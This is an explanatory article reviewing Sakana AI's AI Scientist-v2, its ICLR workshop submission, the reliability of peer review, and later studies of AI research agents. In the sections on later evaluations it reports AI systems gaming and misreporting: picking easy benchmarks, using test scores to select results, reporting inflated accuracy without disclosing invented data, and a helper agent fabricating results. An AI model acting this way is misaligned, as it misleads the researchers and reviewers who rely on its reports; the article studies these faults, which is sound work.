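# Reactions to The AI Scientist-v2 and the debate over automated AI research

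## What Sakana AI did and what it claimed

The AI Scientist-v2 is a software system that uses large language models to carry out machine learning research from first idea to finished paper. The Tokyo company Sakana AI built it with researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the University of Oxford. In March 2025 the company announced that one of the system's papers had passed peer review at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading conferences in the field. *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the company's announcement, presented this as a first, though other companies were making similar claims around the same time. In a footnote the company defined "passing" as an average reviewer score above the workshop's average acceptance threshold.

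The significance of that depends on how machine learning papers are reviewed. Researchers in the field publish their most prestigious work more at conferences than in journals. A few reviewers score each submission without knowing who wrote it, then an organiser or senior reviewer weighs the scores and decides whether to accept it, a step known as the meta-review. Large conferences also host workshops, which are smaller events with their own reviewers and a lower bar for acceptance, where researchers often present early or unfinished work. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) gives an acceptance rate of 70% for the workshop in question and 32% for that year's main ICLR conference.

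### From a broad topic to a finished paper

The first version of The AI Scientist, from August 2024, needed a person to write a code template for each topic. The template was a small working experiment, such as training a tiny language model on Shakespeare. The system proposed changes to that code, ran up to five experiments in sequence, and wrote up the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, covers experiments on diffusion models (which generate data by removing noise), language models, and "grokking" (a network's sudden late improvement on data outside its training set).

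The AI Scientist-v2 needs no template. In their technical report, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) write that the system starts with a broad theme and prompts a language model for ideas that resemble "exciting grant proposals". Each idea is a structured record with a title, a hypothesis, an abstract, and lists of experiments and risks. Before choosing an idea, the model must search Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, at least once to check whether someone has already done the work.

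The experiments then run in four stages. The system first gets a minimal prototype working. Next it tunes the prototype's settings, such as the learning rate, until training is stable on at least two datasets. In the third stage it carries out the main research, and in the fourth it runs ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time to see how much each one matters.

Within each stage, the system searches a tree. Each node is one complete attempt, consisting of a plan, a Python script, its results and its plots. A language model writes the script and the system runs it. The node is marked "buggy" if the script crashes, or if a second model that can read images finds a misleading or unlabelled plot. The system then picks several nodes and creates new ones from them in parallel, either repairing a broken script or improving a working one. A language model judges which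 working attempts look most promising, and at the end of the stage it chooses the node from which the next stage starts. The first version followed a single line of experiments, so a poor early choice affected every later experiment, whereas the tree lets the system return to an earlier attempt.

For the workshop papers, the budget was 21 nodes in the first stage and 12 in each later stage, with at most an hour of running time per node. Each paper took between several hours and 15 hours. The system also repeats selected experiments with different random seeds to report averages and spreads. The system's checks catch crashes and bad plots, but a script that runs cleanly and tests the wrong thing can still count as non-buggy.

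A reasoning model drafts the whole manuscript in one pass, then revises it using feedback on the figures and a reminder of the page limit. The first version of The AI Scientist built its papers piece by piece with a coding assistant.

### The workshop experiment

Sakana AI chose the workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which invites papers on the practical limits of deep learning, especially on methods that did not work as hoped. The workshop's organisers and the ICLR leadership gave permission, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved the study. All parties agreed beforehand that Sakana AI would withdraw any AI-written paper after review, whatever its scores, because researchers had not yet settled whether such papers belong in the scientific record.

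The team submitted three papers, and the workshop reviewed 43 in all. People chose which ideas and which finished manuscripts went forward, but Yamada and colleagues state that nobody edited the text, code or figures. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, did not know which, and could decline to review such papers. (One sentence in the technical report has reviewers learning of "the experiment" only after peer review. The same report elsewhere has them warned in advance, as do the company's announcement and the later article, so the sentence may refer to the details of the study.)

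One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 put it roughly in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers did not conduct a meta-review because the paper was due to be withdrawn. According to Lu and colleagues, the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

The other two papers scored too low to be accepted. One, on how wrong labels in training data affect a model's confidence, got a 3 from each of the two reviewers whose comments Yamada and colleagues reprint. One reviewer called it unfinished, and it did contain question marks where references should have been. It also discussed the effect of a correction technique that the system had coded but never run. The other paper, on recognising crop pests in photographs, got scores of 3, 7 and 4. The system could not fetch a suitable dataset for it, so the team downloaded one and cut it to a tenth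 of its size. The paper gave the full count of 25,126 images, although the experiments had used about 2,500.

In a comparison table in the technical report, Yamada and colleagues listed the result as "Workshop Acceptance-Worthy". *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Sakana AI's successor system, later listed it as "Conference Workshop Acceptance". The earlier phrase is more accurate because the submitted paper never received a final decision.

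### The accepted paper

The paper "Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization" is about compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. A person who understands "3+4" and "7×2" can usually work out "3×4", because they know the parts and how they combine. Neural networks are known to often do badly at this.

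The system's idea was to change what the network learns to minimise. Training normally reduces one number, the loss, which measures how wrong the answers are. "Regularisation" means adding a second term that penalises solutions of an unwanted kind. The network here was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a running summary, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The added term penalises large jumps in that summary:

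total loss = main loss + λ × compositional loss

compositional loss = average over the sequence of ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖²

Here hₜ is the hidden state at step t, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The hope was that a hidden state that changes gradually would build up its meaning piece by piece.

The penalty didn't help, a negative result that suited this workshop. The system trained networks on 1,000 random arithmetic expressions and tested them on 200 more. Without the penalty, the network got about 84% of the test questions right. Raising λ made the steps smaller, as intended, but did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Expressions with more kinds of operator were harder with or without the penalty.

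The finished paper uses toy arithmetic, which is also much less than was planned in the original proposal. The idea record listed two standard benchmarks for compositional generalisation, a machine translation task, a task of turning questions into database queries, and comparisons with rival methods.

The reviewers liked the clear account of a failure. They also wanted to know why small steps should encourage compositionality, which the paper barely explains. They objected that the main conclusions about "neural networks" rested on the LSTM alone, and asked for tests beyond synthetic arithmetic. Two of the three reviewers allowed Yamada and colleagues to print their reviews. The reviewer who gave a 7 was fairly confident. One who gave a 6 wrote two short paragraphs and chose a confidence rating of 2, which on the workshop's form means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central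 parts of the paper.

Unlike the reviewers, Sakana AI's team read the code. The penalty in the code acts on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each symbol before the LSTM processes it, and not on the hidden state, as in the paper's equation. A symbol's embedding is the same wherever the symbol appears, so the program was in effect pushing the embeddings of neighbouring symbols such as "3" and "+" closer together, which is a different experiment from the one in the equation. The reviewer who gave a 7 summarised the method as the paper describes it, with the hidden state.

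The data had a worse problem. The program made each expression from two digits between 1 and 9 and an operator, which allows only 81 different expressions per operator. The team regenerated the data ten times with addition and multiplication and found that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set. The true overlap was probably higher. Two operators give 162 possible expressions, and a thousand random draws will include almost all of them, so nearly every test question should also have appeared in training. (Counting repeated test questions only once gives a figure of about 57%.) Either way, much of the test consisted of combinations the networks had already seen, although the paper was meant to measure how they handle new ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the negative result, though the result may still be true.

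Some of the paper's claims also contradicted its figures. In an appendix, the system compared the plain LSTM to one that had an attention mechanism, which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input. According to the text, the two performed about equally well, but the figure shows the attention version at 100%, far ahead of the plain LSTM. When the team reran the code with the numbers 10 to 19 instead of 1 to 9, the attention version dropped to 56% and the plain LSTM fell from 85% to zero.

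The system made a citation error that Sakana AI itself called embarrassing. It credited the LSTM to a 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow and co-authors. Most people in the field would know that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced it in 1997.

The team scored all three papers as if it were reviewing them. It gave the accepted paper 5 out of 10 by workshop standards, a borderline accept, and 4 by main-conference standards, a borderline reject. The other two got 3 and 2. Sakana AI said in its original announcement that none of the three was fit for the main ICLR conference.

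### Three documents, and two sets of models

The workshop reviewed the paper on compositional regularisation, whose author line reads "AI Scientist-v2". No conference or journal has published it, but anyone can read it in the appendix of the technical report, with the team's critical comments in the margins. Eight people wrote the technical report, which dates from April 2025. The same eight wrote the article published in *Nature* in March 2026, which describes both versions of the system, reports the workshop experiment and adds new tests.

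The *Nature* article is about the AI system and was not written by it, though people who hear of "the AI Scientist paper" in *Nature* could easily think otherwise. The name adds to the confusion because Lu and colleagues use "The AI Scientist" for both versions of the system. They call one "template-based" and the other, The AI Scientist-v2, "template-free". In its own post about the article, Sakana AI describes it as a paper about the work and repeats that it withdrew the machine-written paper.

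Lu and colleagues list OpenAI's o3 for ideas and for criticising code, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for writing it, but neither model can have produced the workshop papers. The supplement to a later version of the article, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), dates the model versions used in its newer tests to April 16, 2025 for o3 and May 14, 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, both after Sakana AI had announced its result. Yamada and colleagues say the workshop system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write code, GPT-4o to give feedback and summarise results, and reasoning models such as o1 for the manuscript. All three named models date from 2024. The supplement also lists different search settings for the ICLR experiment and the later comparison of models. The scores of 6, 7 and 6 therefore come from an older set-up than the one most of the *Nature* article describes.

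## Whether a workshop acceptance shows that AI can do research

Sakana AI's team drew a large conclusion from one workshop paper. In the *Nature* article, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, they describe blind peer review as "perhaps the ultimate and fairest test" of the system's work. They also write that the outcome demonstrates a growing capacity of AI for scientific reasoning. The argument rests on three premises:

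1. A paper by The AI Scientist-v2 passed peer review.
2. No human contributed to the paper.
3. Passing peer review is a measure of research ability.

Much of the evidence against these premises comes from the team's own documents.

### Whether the paper passed peer review

The paper never had a meta-review, and Sakana AI acknowledged in its announcement that the organisers could in theory have rejected it at that stage. A month later Yamada and colleagues dropped that caveat and wrote that the paper "would have been accepted after meta-review were it human-generated". According to Sakana AI's team, the organisers thought they would very probably have accepted it. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* includes remarks by one of the organisers, the University of Chicago data scientist Aaron Schein, but they are about AI-written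 papers in general, which he thinks nobody can now prevent.

The paper's rank makes the organisers' reported opinion believable. It placed in the top 45% of 43 submissions, or roughly 19th, and a workshop that accepts 70% would take about 30. A meta-reviewer would have needed a particular reason to reject it. The faults in the code would have been reason enough, but the reviewers had not read the code.

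Passing review at the workshop also meant less than it would have at the main conference, because the workshop accepted 70% of its submissions and the main conference accepted 32%. Jeff Clune, the study's principal investigator, told Scientific American that the system's papers "are okay but not great". Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, said that the main conference's rules do not allow purely AI-written papers, so repeating the test there would need special permission.

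Another worry is that the workshop invited negative results. Most attempts to improve a neural network fail, and this workshop let a system submit its failures. The team also gave the system the workshop's theme as the prompt for ideas and had it write the manuscript with instructions tailored to a workshop on negative results.

Sakana AI answered this criticism in advance, arguing that researchers tend to report only their successes and that science suffers when failures have no reliable place to be published. This is a good defence of the workshop but a weaker defence of this paper. A negative result is useful only if the experiment tested the idea. Here the code did not match the method in the paper, and the test questions overlapped with the training data. A reader who trusted the paper might abandon an approach that the system had never tried.

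### How much people contributed

Sakana AI described the human role more fully over time. In March 2025 it wrote that people "merely" gave the system a broad topic and picked three papers. The *Nature* article a year later describes the team manually filtering "the most promising outputs at each stage". Yamada and colleagues had already disclosed most of this filtering in April 2025, when they reported choosing the ideas, changing the prompt to get more applied ideas, running each chosen idea several times with different random seeds, and keeping the best manuscript.

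The supplement to the later version of *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* gives the number of candidates behind each submission:

| Submitted paper | Ideas | Experiments | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation (the one that scored 6.33) | 25 | 8 | 24 |
| Wrong labels in training data | the same 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Crop pests | 136 | 16 | 6 |

In total, people chose three papers from 161 ideas, 30 experiments and 37 write-ups. (The technical report mentions only about twenty ideas in each of two batches, so the two accounts do not agree.)

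Some of this filtering was clerical, such as throwing out manuscripts with missing figures or too many pages. Some took expertise, such as judging whether an idea was within reach of current language models and discarding experiments whose design did not match the hypothesis. The team missed some faults, so the human filter was weaker than the list of criteria suggests. The paper on wrong labels went to the workshop with question marks in place of references, which was one of the faults they were checking for, and the accepted paper went in with code that did not match its equation.

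Yamada and colleagues reply that the filtering did not change the papers themselves. Without it, they write, the system would have produced the same final papers along with others, at a greater total cost. They compare the selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit.

The reply is right about the authorship of the accepted paper, since choosing one finished draft out of 24 does not change its text. It is weaker for the paper on crop pests, because the team rewrote the prompt to favour fields such as agriculture and public health, picked out some real-world datasets, and then chose from the 136 ideas one that fitted the pest photographs. A longer unsupervised run would not have downloaded that dataset.

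Even for the accepted paper, the reply leaves out the work of finding it. If the system had given all 25 ideas the same treatment as the one behind this paper, it would have produced 600 write-ups, and someone would have had to pick out the good one. The workshop reviewed 43 papers in all, and Sakana AI had agreed with the organisers to submit three so as not to overburden the reviewers. Part of the "greater total cost" would have fallen on those reviewers. In the abstract of a talk at the workshop, *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the team listed the time it takes to verify AI outputs as an open problem.

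Recognising which result is worth pursuing is also a large part of research. The authors agree that the system is poor at this, and say in the supplement that it lacks "taste", the sense of whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery. The unfiltered run in their reply would still have contained the accepted paper, but not the judgement used to select it.

The system produced a passable paper within 15 hours, and Clune estimated for Scientific American that it cost about $140. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who was not involved in the study, told the magazine that a graduate student might take a full semester to produce a first accepted workshop paper. If the $140 covers a single run, it leaves out the discarded experiments and write-ups, and the hours people spent reading them.

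### What an acceptance measures

Even if the paper had gone through a complete review with no human selection, it would still be unclear how much one acceptance shows about the quality of the work. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, which has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) describe the larger of the two trials in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*. They copied 882 submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and senior reviewer, none of whom knew about the duplication. The committees reached different decisions on 203 papers, or 23.0%. In the 2014 trial, committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%.

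A disagreement rate of 23% sounds tolerable until one works out what chance would give. The committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. Two committees that accepted papers at random at that rate would disagree whenever one said yes and the other no:

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1%

The two committees still disagreed about two-thirds as often as they would have if they had chosen papers by lottery. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half (50.6%). When the organisers asked about the split decisions, senior reviewers said in 48% of their answers that the paper could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

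The AI-written paper would probably be accepted again on a second try, but mostly because the workshop accepts 70% of submissions. Even a random draw would accept it seven times out of ten. The 50% chance of rejection on a second try is the figure for a conference that accepts only about a quarter of its papers, so it doesn't apply to this workshop.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, add an objection specific to AI. AI can generate papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. They also point out that a reviewer with a few hours and no stake in the question may not establish whether a finding is correct. They propose shadow evaluations instead, in which an AI works on the research question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the result.

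Sakana AI reported both of its rejected papers in the original announcement, and the *Nature* article states that the team submitted to no other venue, so the charge of hidden failures does not apply to the company. The full record is one success in three attempts, which is too few to show much.

Suppose each paper has the same chance p of acceptance, and that the decisions are independent. The chance of at least one acceptance among three papers is then

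1 − (1 − p)³

and the chance of exactly one is 3p(1 − p)².

| Chance of acceptance per paper | At least one of three | Exactly one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 97% | 19% |
| 30% | 66% | 44% |
| 10% | 27% | 24% |

A system whose papers were as good as the workshop's average submission, with a 70% chance of acceptance each, would almost certainly get at least one of three accepted. But a system with a 10% chance per paper would also do so more than a quarter of the time. The actual result, exactly one acceptance, is slightly more likely for the 10% system than for the 70% system. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true acceptance rate runs from under 1% to about 91%.

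The same system wrote all three papers and the same people chose them, so the outcomes were probably not independent. That makes them somewhat weaker evidence than three separate trials would be. Any acceptance rate estimated from them also applies only to hand-picked papers, and the 34 write-ups that were not submitted were presumably weaker.

Schneider told Scientific American that a "mediocre graduate student" could surely get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70% of submissions. Yamada and colleagues would not necessarily disagree, since they say in the technical report that they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives review, and that they left the success rate to future work. One acceptance is enough to settle that question, but not to estimate how often the system would produce something a laboratory could use.

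### Whether newer models write better papers

The *Nature* article also reports evidence that does not depend on the workshop. The team ran The AI Scientist with language models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models produced papers with higher scores. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). If the trend is real and continues, later versions will produce better papers, so the modest quality of the workshop papers matters less.

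The samples are small. Each model's score is an average over six papers with the template-free system (two write-ups for each of three ideas) and over three papers with the older template-based system. A related result, that papers improve when the system may run more experiments, is based on 30 scores for each experiment budget, but according to the supplement these are five reviews each of six papers.

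The larger difficulty is that the grades come from the Automated Reviewer, which Sakana AI built on OpenAI's o4-mini. It reads the text of a paper, writes five reviews following NeurIPS guidelines, and then, in the role of a senior reviewer, merges them into a recommendation to accept or reject. It does not examine the code or search the literature.

The team compared the automated reviewer's recommendations with real ICLR decisions and reported that it performs about as well as people. Its balanced accuracy was 0.66 on papers from 2025, which came out too late to be in the model's training data. The human figure was also 0.66. The team took it from the NeurIPS experiment by treating one committee's decisions as correct and scoring the other's against them.

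Balanced accuracy averages the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. It is used because ordinary accuracy can make a useless reviewer look better than chance. A reviewer that rejected everything would have been correct on 56% of the 2025 papers in this test, but its balanced accuracy would have been 0.50, the same as guessing.

An average can hide a difference between its parts, and here it does:

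| | Wrongly accepts (share of rejected papers) | Wrongly rejects (share of accepted papers) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | 17% | 52% | 0.66 |
| Automated Reviewer (ICLR 2025) | 52% | 17% | 0.66 |

The first column is the false positive rate. The human committee was strict and missed about half of the papers that the other committee wanted. The Automated Reviewer makes the opposite mistake and recommends about half of the papers that the conference turned down. At a conference that accepts 32% of submissions, it would accept about 62 papers in every 100, and about 35 of those would be ones the conference had rejected. For judging whether a machine-written paper is good enough, this is the more damaging kind of error. (The comparison is rough, as the authors say, because the two conferences had different papers.)

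The leniency came partly from the prompt's wording. In a test of different prompts, adding an instruction to reject when in doubt cut wrongful acceptances from 45% to 18% but raised wrongful rejections from 15% to 41%. Balanced accuracy hardly changed, and the team kept the original prompt. The article's claim that recent papers approach the borderline for workshops therefore depends a good deal on where the prompt sets that borderline.

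A lenient grader can still rank papers correctly, and ranking is enough to show a trend. The Automated Reviewer has some ability to rank papers. Given one accepted and one rejected paper from 2025, it would rate the accepted one higher about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the improvement is probably real, since the length of the tasks that AI can complete reliably has been growing quickly, as the paper notes. But newer models also write more fluent and complete-looking papers, and a reviewer that sees only the text may reward the writing along with the research.

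Experiments on AI reviewers summarised in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) make that concern more serious. In one, AI agents wrote papers about experiments that nobody had run, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. Some of the reviewers noted concerns about integrity but gave passing scores anyway. In another, changing a paper's style without changing its content changed its score. In a third, an automated auditor looked for hidden faults in AI-generated research. It was right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript, and 81.5% when it also had the records of how the system had done the work. None of these experiments tested Sakana AI's reviewer, but that reviewer also works from the manuscript alone, and the mismatch between code and equation in the accepted workshop paper is the kind of fault that a reviewer can't see without the code.

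The three workshop papers allow a small direct comparison between the Automated Reviewer and people. With its usual prompt, it rated all three below the bar for a top conference, which matches the team's own view. After the team adjusted the prompt for a workshop, it passed only the paper that the human reviewers had favoured. That is encouraging, though a random pick from three papers would match one time in three. The reviewer runs on o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, after Sakana AI had announced the scores, so the team probably knew which paper ought to pass when it adjusted the prompt.

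## What tests of AI research systems have found

The workshop reviewers saw only finished papers. Other researchers have run AI research systems themselves and read the code, or asked specialists to examine the results. The systems changed a great deal between early 2025 and late 2026, so each finding applies mainly to the version tested.

### The first version of The AI Scientist

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the first AI Scientist, which extends a code template written by a person. They released the study in February 2025, a month before Sakana AI announced the workshop result, and *SIGIR Forum* later published it.

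Baumgart, then a third-year computer science student, installed the system and connected it to OpenAI's GPT-4o. He also wrote the template, a small program that learns to predict how people will rate films. The system's task was to make such recommendation programs use less energy. The team supplied two starting ideas and the system added ten.

The system classed all twelve ideas as new. To check an idea, it searches Semantic Scholar by keyword, reads the titles and abstracts of up to ten results at a time, and counts the idea as new if nothing clearly matches. One of the twelve was micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent, a standard training method that adjusts a model slightly after each small batch of examples. Micro-batching, which works through those batches in smaller pieces, was already well documented. At most, its use for saving energy in film recommendations might have been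 new. The system also counted one of the team's own starting ideas, "e-fold cross-validation", as new, although Semantic Scholar listed papers with that exact term.

Five of the twelve experiments (42%) failed because the system could not fix its own coding errors. Some of the others did not test the intended idea. One involved e-fold cross-validation, which estimates a model's accuracy by repeating the test on different slices of the data and saves energy by using only as many slices as necessary. The system planned to try two, three, four and five slices, but its code used only two. It also never reran the standard method for comparison.

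Each of the seven experiments that ran led to a paper, and four of the papers contained wrong or invented numbers. The median paper cited five sources, and only five of the 34 references across all seven papers dated from 2020 or later. One paper still contained the placeholder text "Conclusions Here". Another presented a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as a gain in energy efficiency, although the program used more memory.

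The system's built-in reviewer rejected all seven papers but missed their most serious faults. It also reviewed ten human-written papers, five of which had been accepted by conferences, and rejected nine. The only one it accepted had been rejected by human reviewers. The later Automated Reviewer errs toward accepting papers.

The seven papers cost $42 in model fees, or $6 each, and Beel and colleagues found Sakana AI's figure of about $15 realistic. People also spent about 3.5 hours on each paper, not counting installation. The team compared the results to the work of "an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline". But they called the system a significant leap forward, because almost nothing could produce a whole paper a few years earlier, and they expected better engineering to remove most of the faults.

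The evaluation covered one topic, one dataset and one template, and used a 2024 language model. The AI Scientist-v2 runs its experiments differently, so the 42% failure rate is little evidence of its reliability. The second version does seem to share the first's problem with weak citations. Beel and colleagues noticed that the first version's papers often cited Ian Goodfellow's deep learning textbook, which the second version later wrongly cited as the source of the LSTM.

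### Faults that readers of a paper cannot see

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, an open-source system that people can guide at each stage. Anthropic was phasing out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which v2 had used to write code, so they replaced it with OpenAI's o3-mini. Their set-up therefore differs somewhat from the one that produced the workshop papers.

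A language model may already have seen the answers to any published test, so Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, which is accepted only if it satisfies a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles". The research system has to develop a program that learns the rule from examples. They then looked for four faults.

The first test examined how the systems choose benchmarks, the datasets used to compare methods. Choosing easy ones can make a method look better than it is. The researchers made 20 versions of a puzzle in five grades of difficulty, disguised the grades, and asked each system to choose four. When the list included the best previous score on each version, 47% of The AI Scientist-v2's choices came from the easiest grade. Without those scores, 18% did, close to the 20% expected by chance. Agent Laboratory usually chose the first four versions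 on the list, whatever they were.

The next test was for data leakage, where a program learns from the answers it will later be tested on. The team secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test answers, so that even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should have scored only 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist-v2 exceeded that ceiling in five of 20 runs, and in three of them it reported 100%. It had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, rather than learning from the test answers. Its papers sometimes did not mention this, so a reader would have taken 100% as a result on the original test.

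To test for misuse of metrics, the team defined two equally reasonable ways of scoring the puzzle and arranged the errors so that one score came out lower. Reporting only the higher score would suggest dishonesty, but neither system did this systematically. The AI Scientist-v2 usually reported both scores, and in the two runs where it reported just one, it gave the lower. But in 16 of 40 runs it used some other measure instead, contrary to its instructions.

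The clearest fault was a form of p-hacking, which means running or analysing an experiment in many ways and reporting only the favourable outcome. Machine learning researchers set aside a test set and use it once, at the end, because a program chosen for its test score will look better than it is. In v2, a language model has access to the test scores when it chooses among candidate experiments.

To measure the effect, Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 projects and ranked them by their results on the training data and the validation data (which researchers use for tuning). They then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have gone on choosing the same candidates. The AI Scientist-v2 did not. The table gives the number of times it chose each candidate in 200 trials with the original test scores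 and 200 with the reversed ones:

| Rank on training and validation data | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 164 | 63 |
| Second | 16 | 2 |
| Third | 15 | 7 |
| Fourth | 5 | 30 |
| Worst | 0 | 98 |

Agent Laboratory shifted in the same direction, but less. The experiment shows that v2 uses test scores to choose between candidates. It doesn't show how much this inflates the results in a typical paper, since candidates that do well in training usually do well on the test too. The accepted workshop paper reported a failure, so a bias towards good scores can hardly have helped it.

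Finally, the team tested whether an outsider could detect these faults. For each fault, they gave a language model 200 projects to audit, half of which had the fault. With only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. The team planted the data leakage and metric misuse faults by hand, and natural ones might be harder to find. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any AI-generated paper.

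### Newer agents on unpublished questions

In their shadow evaluations, published in August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested general-purpose agents built on much newer models, not Sakana AI's system. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, from a group that included the UK AI Security Institute, concerned the "personas" language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other, from the University of Toronto, called for a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model for tables was built to handle.

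Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a model operate a computer. Each had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional computing credits, and open access to the web. The original authors, grading as conference reviewers, gave the agent's persona paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and its paper on tables 1 out of 6 (strong reject).

The agents did much better at engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The graders also found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and close to their own early ideas.

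The agents were more honest than the system Beel and colleagues tested. In five cases a helper agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent caught all five before the final draft. The agents tended to drop attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and both papers reported their negative results.

Kirgis and colleagues trace the rejections to five failings. The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires, and drew broad conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers pointed this out, the agents added caveats instead of designing a better experiment. They did not start again when an approach failed. The agent working on tables had rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, and spent the remaining days defending the conclusion that no good detector existed. The agents managed their resources badly, leaving more than half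 of their model credits unspent. They lost track of instructions, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The team repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, both made by OpenAI. This time a loop sent the agent back to work whenever it stopped early. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial changes, but it still made no new contribution.

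Two papers are too small a sample to represent all AI research. The graders were also co-authors of the evaluation, had spent months on their own answers, and knew that an AI had written the work. Members of the core team disclosed that they were already known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. The title of their AI as Normal Technology blog post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, is broader than two cases can support. Still, bias probably doesn't fully explain the low grades, because the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections and whether a paper meets the page limit is not a matter of opinion.

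Cong Lu, one of the developers of The AI Scientist, has argued that a more constrained set-up would fix some of the faults. That is plausible for page limits and budgets, which software can enforce, but less clear for research judgment. The team had already asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the agents' instructions and tools after trial runs, with little success, and the loop in the repeat experiment replaced underspending with overspending.

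The grades of 1 and 2 describe agents from the middle of 2026, and models have improved since. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Kirgis and colleagues also could not use Fable 5 for the research itself, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

### Better results on more closely defined problems

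A tightly constrained system from Google did much better on a different kind of task. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave their system 107 problems from papers accepted at leading machine learning conferences. For each problem, it had to invent a method that beat the published one, then write its own paper. Separate agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and criticised the results, and an idea advanced only if it beat the existing method. The system succeeded on 86 of the 107. The average improvement was 25.2% and the median 7.7%, so a few very large gains pull up the average. Each problem took two to three days and cost about $3,800.

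Two AI reviewers scored the papers. One, ScholarPeer, also guided revisions inside the system, so its 92% acceptance rate is weak evidence of their quality. The other, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, had no role in producing the papers and accepted 72% of them. It also accepted 76% of a sample of human papers from NeurIPS 2025 and none of three papers by The AI Scientist-v2, so by this measure the field had advanced considerably in eighteen months.

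There are reasons to discount the 72%. It covers only the 86 successes, and the rate drops to about 58% if the 21 problems that produced no successful paper are included. Kirgis and colleagues also found that the Stanford reviewer was the most lenient of the AI tools their agents used, and that it had recommended accepting early drafts of work that human experts later rejected. In a test on 49 problems, a second round of revision raised ScholarPeer's acceptance rate from 80% to 94% while the Stanford reviewer's fell from 73% to 69%, so by then the system seems to have been tailoring its papers to ScholarPeer.

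The human reviews are stronger evidence. Nine experienced reviewers assessed 33 of the papers and rated them equal overall to the accepted human papers, slightly weaker on method and better on the breadth of experiments. Nam and colleagues also checked the papers against their code, using an audit from Google Research's *Science One Framework*, which had earlier compared its own system with The AI Scientist-v2 and others. The description of the method matched the code in 38 of 49 papers before a final repair step and in all 49 afterwards. The developers ran these checks themselves, but the checks address the fault that undermined Sakana AI's workshop paper.

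ScientistTwo's success is consistent with the shadow evaluations because people had already done part of the research for it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that they supplied problems from published papers, along with the datasets and measures of success. The system therefore always had a score to beat, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide what would count as an answer.

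Results are more modest when the AI also chooses the question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) covers five papers from a system that did so. One AI reviewer, Gemini 4 Argon, rated all five as workshop level. A stricter one, Muse Wonder, was less sure they met that standard and rated none as good enough for a main conference. Both gave the papers high scores for correctness and lower scores for novelty.

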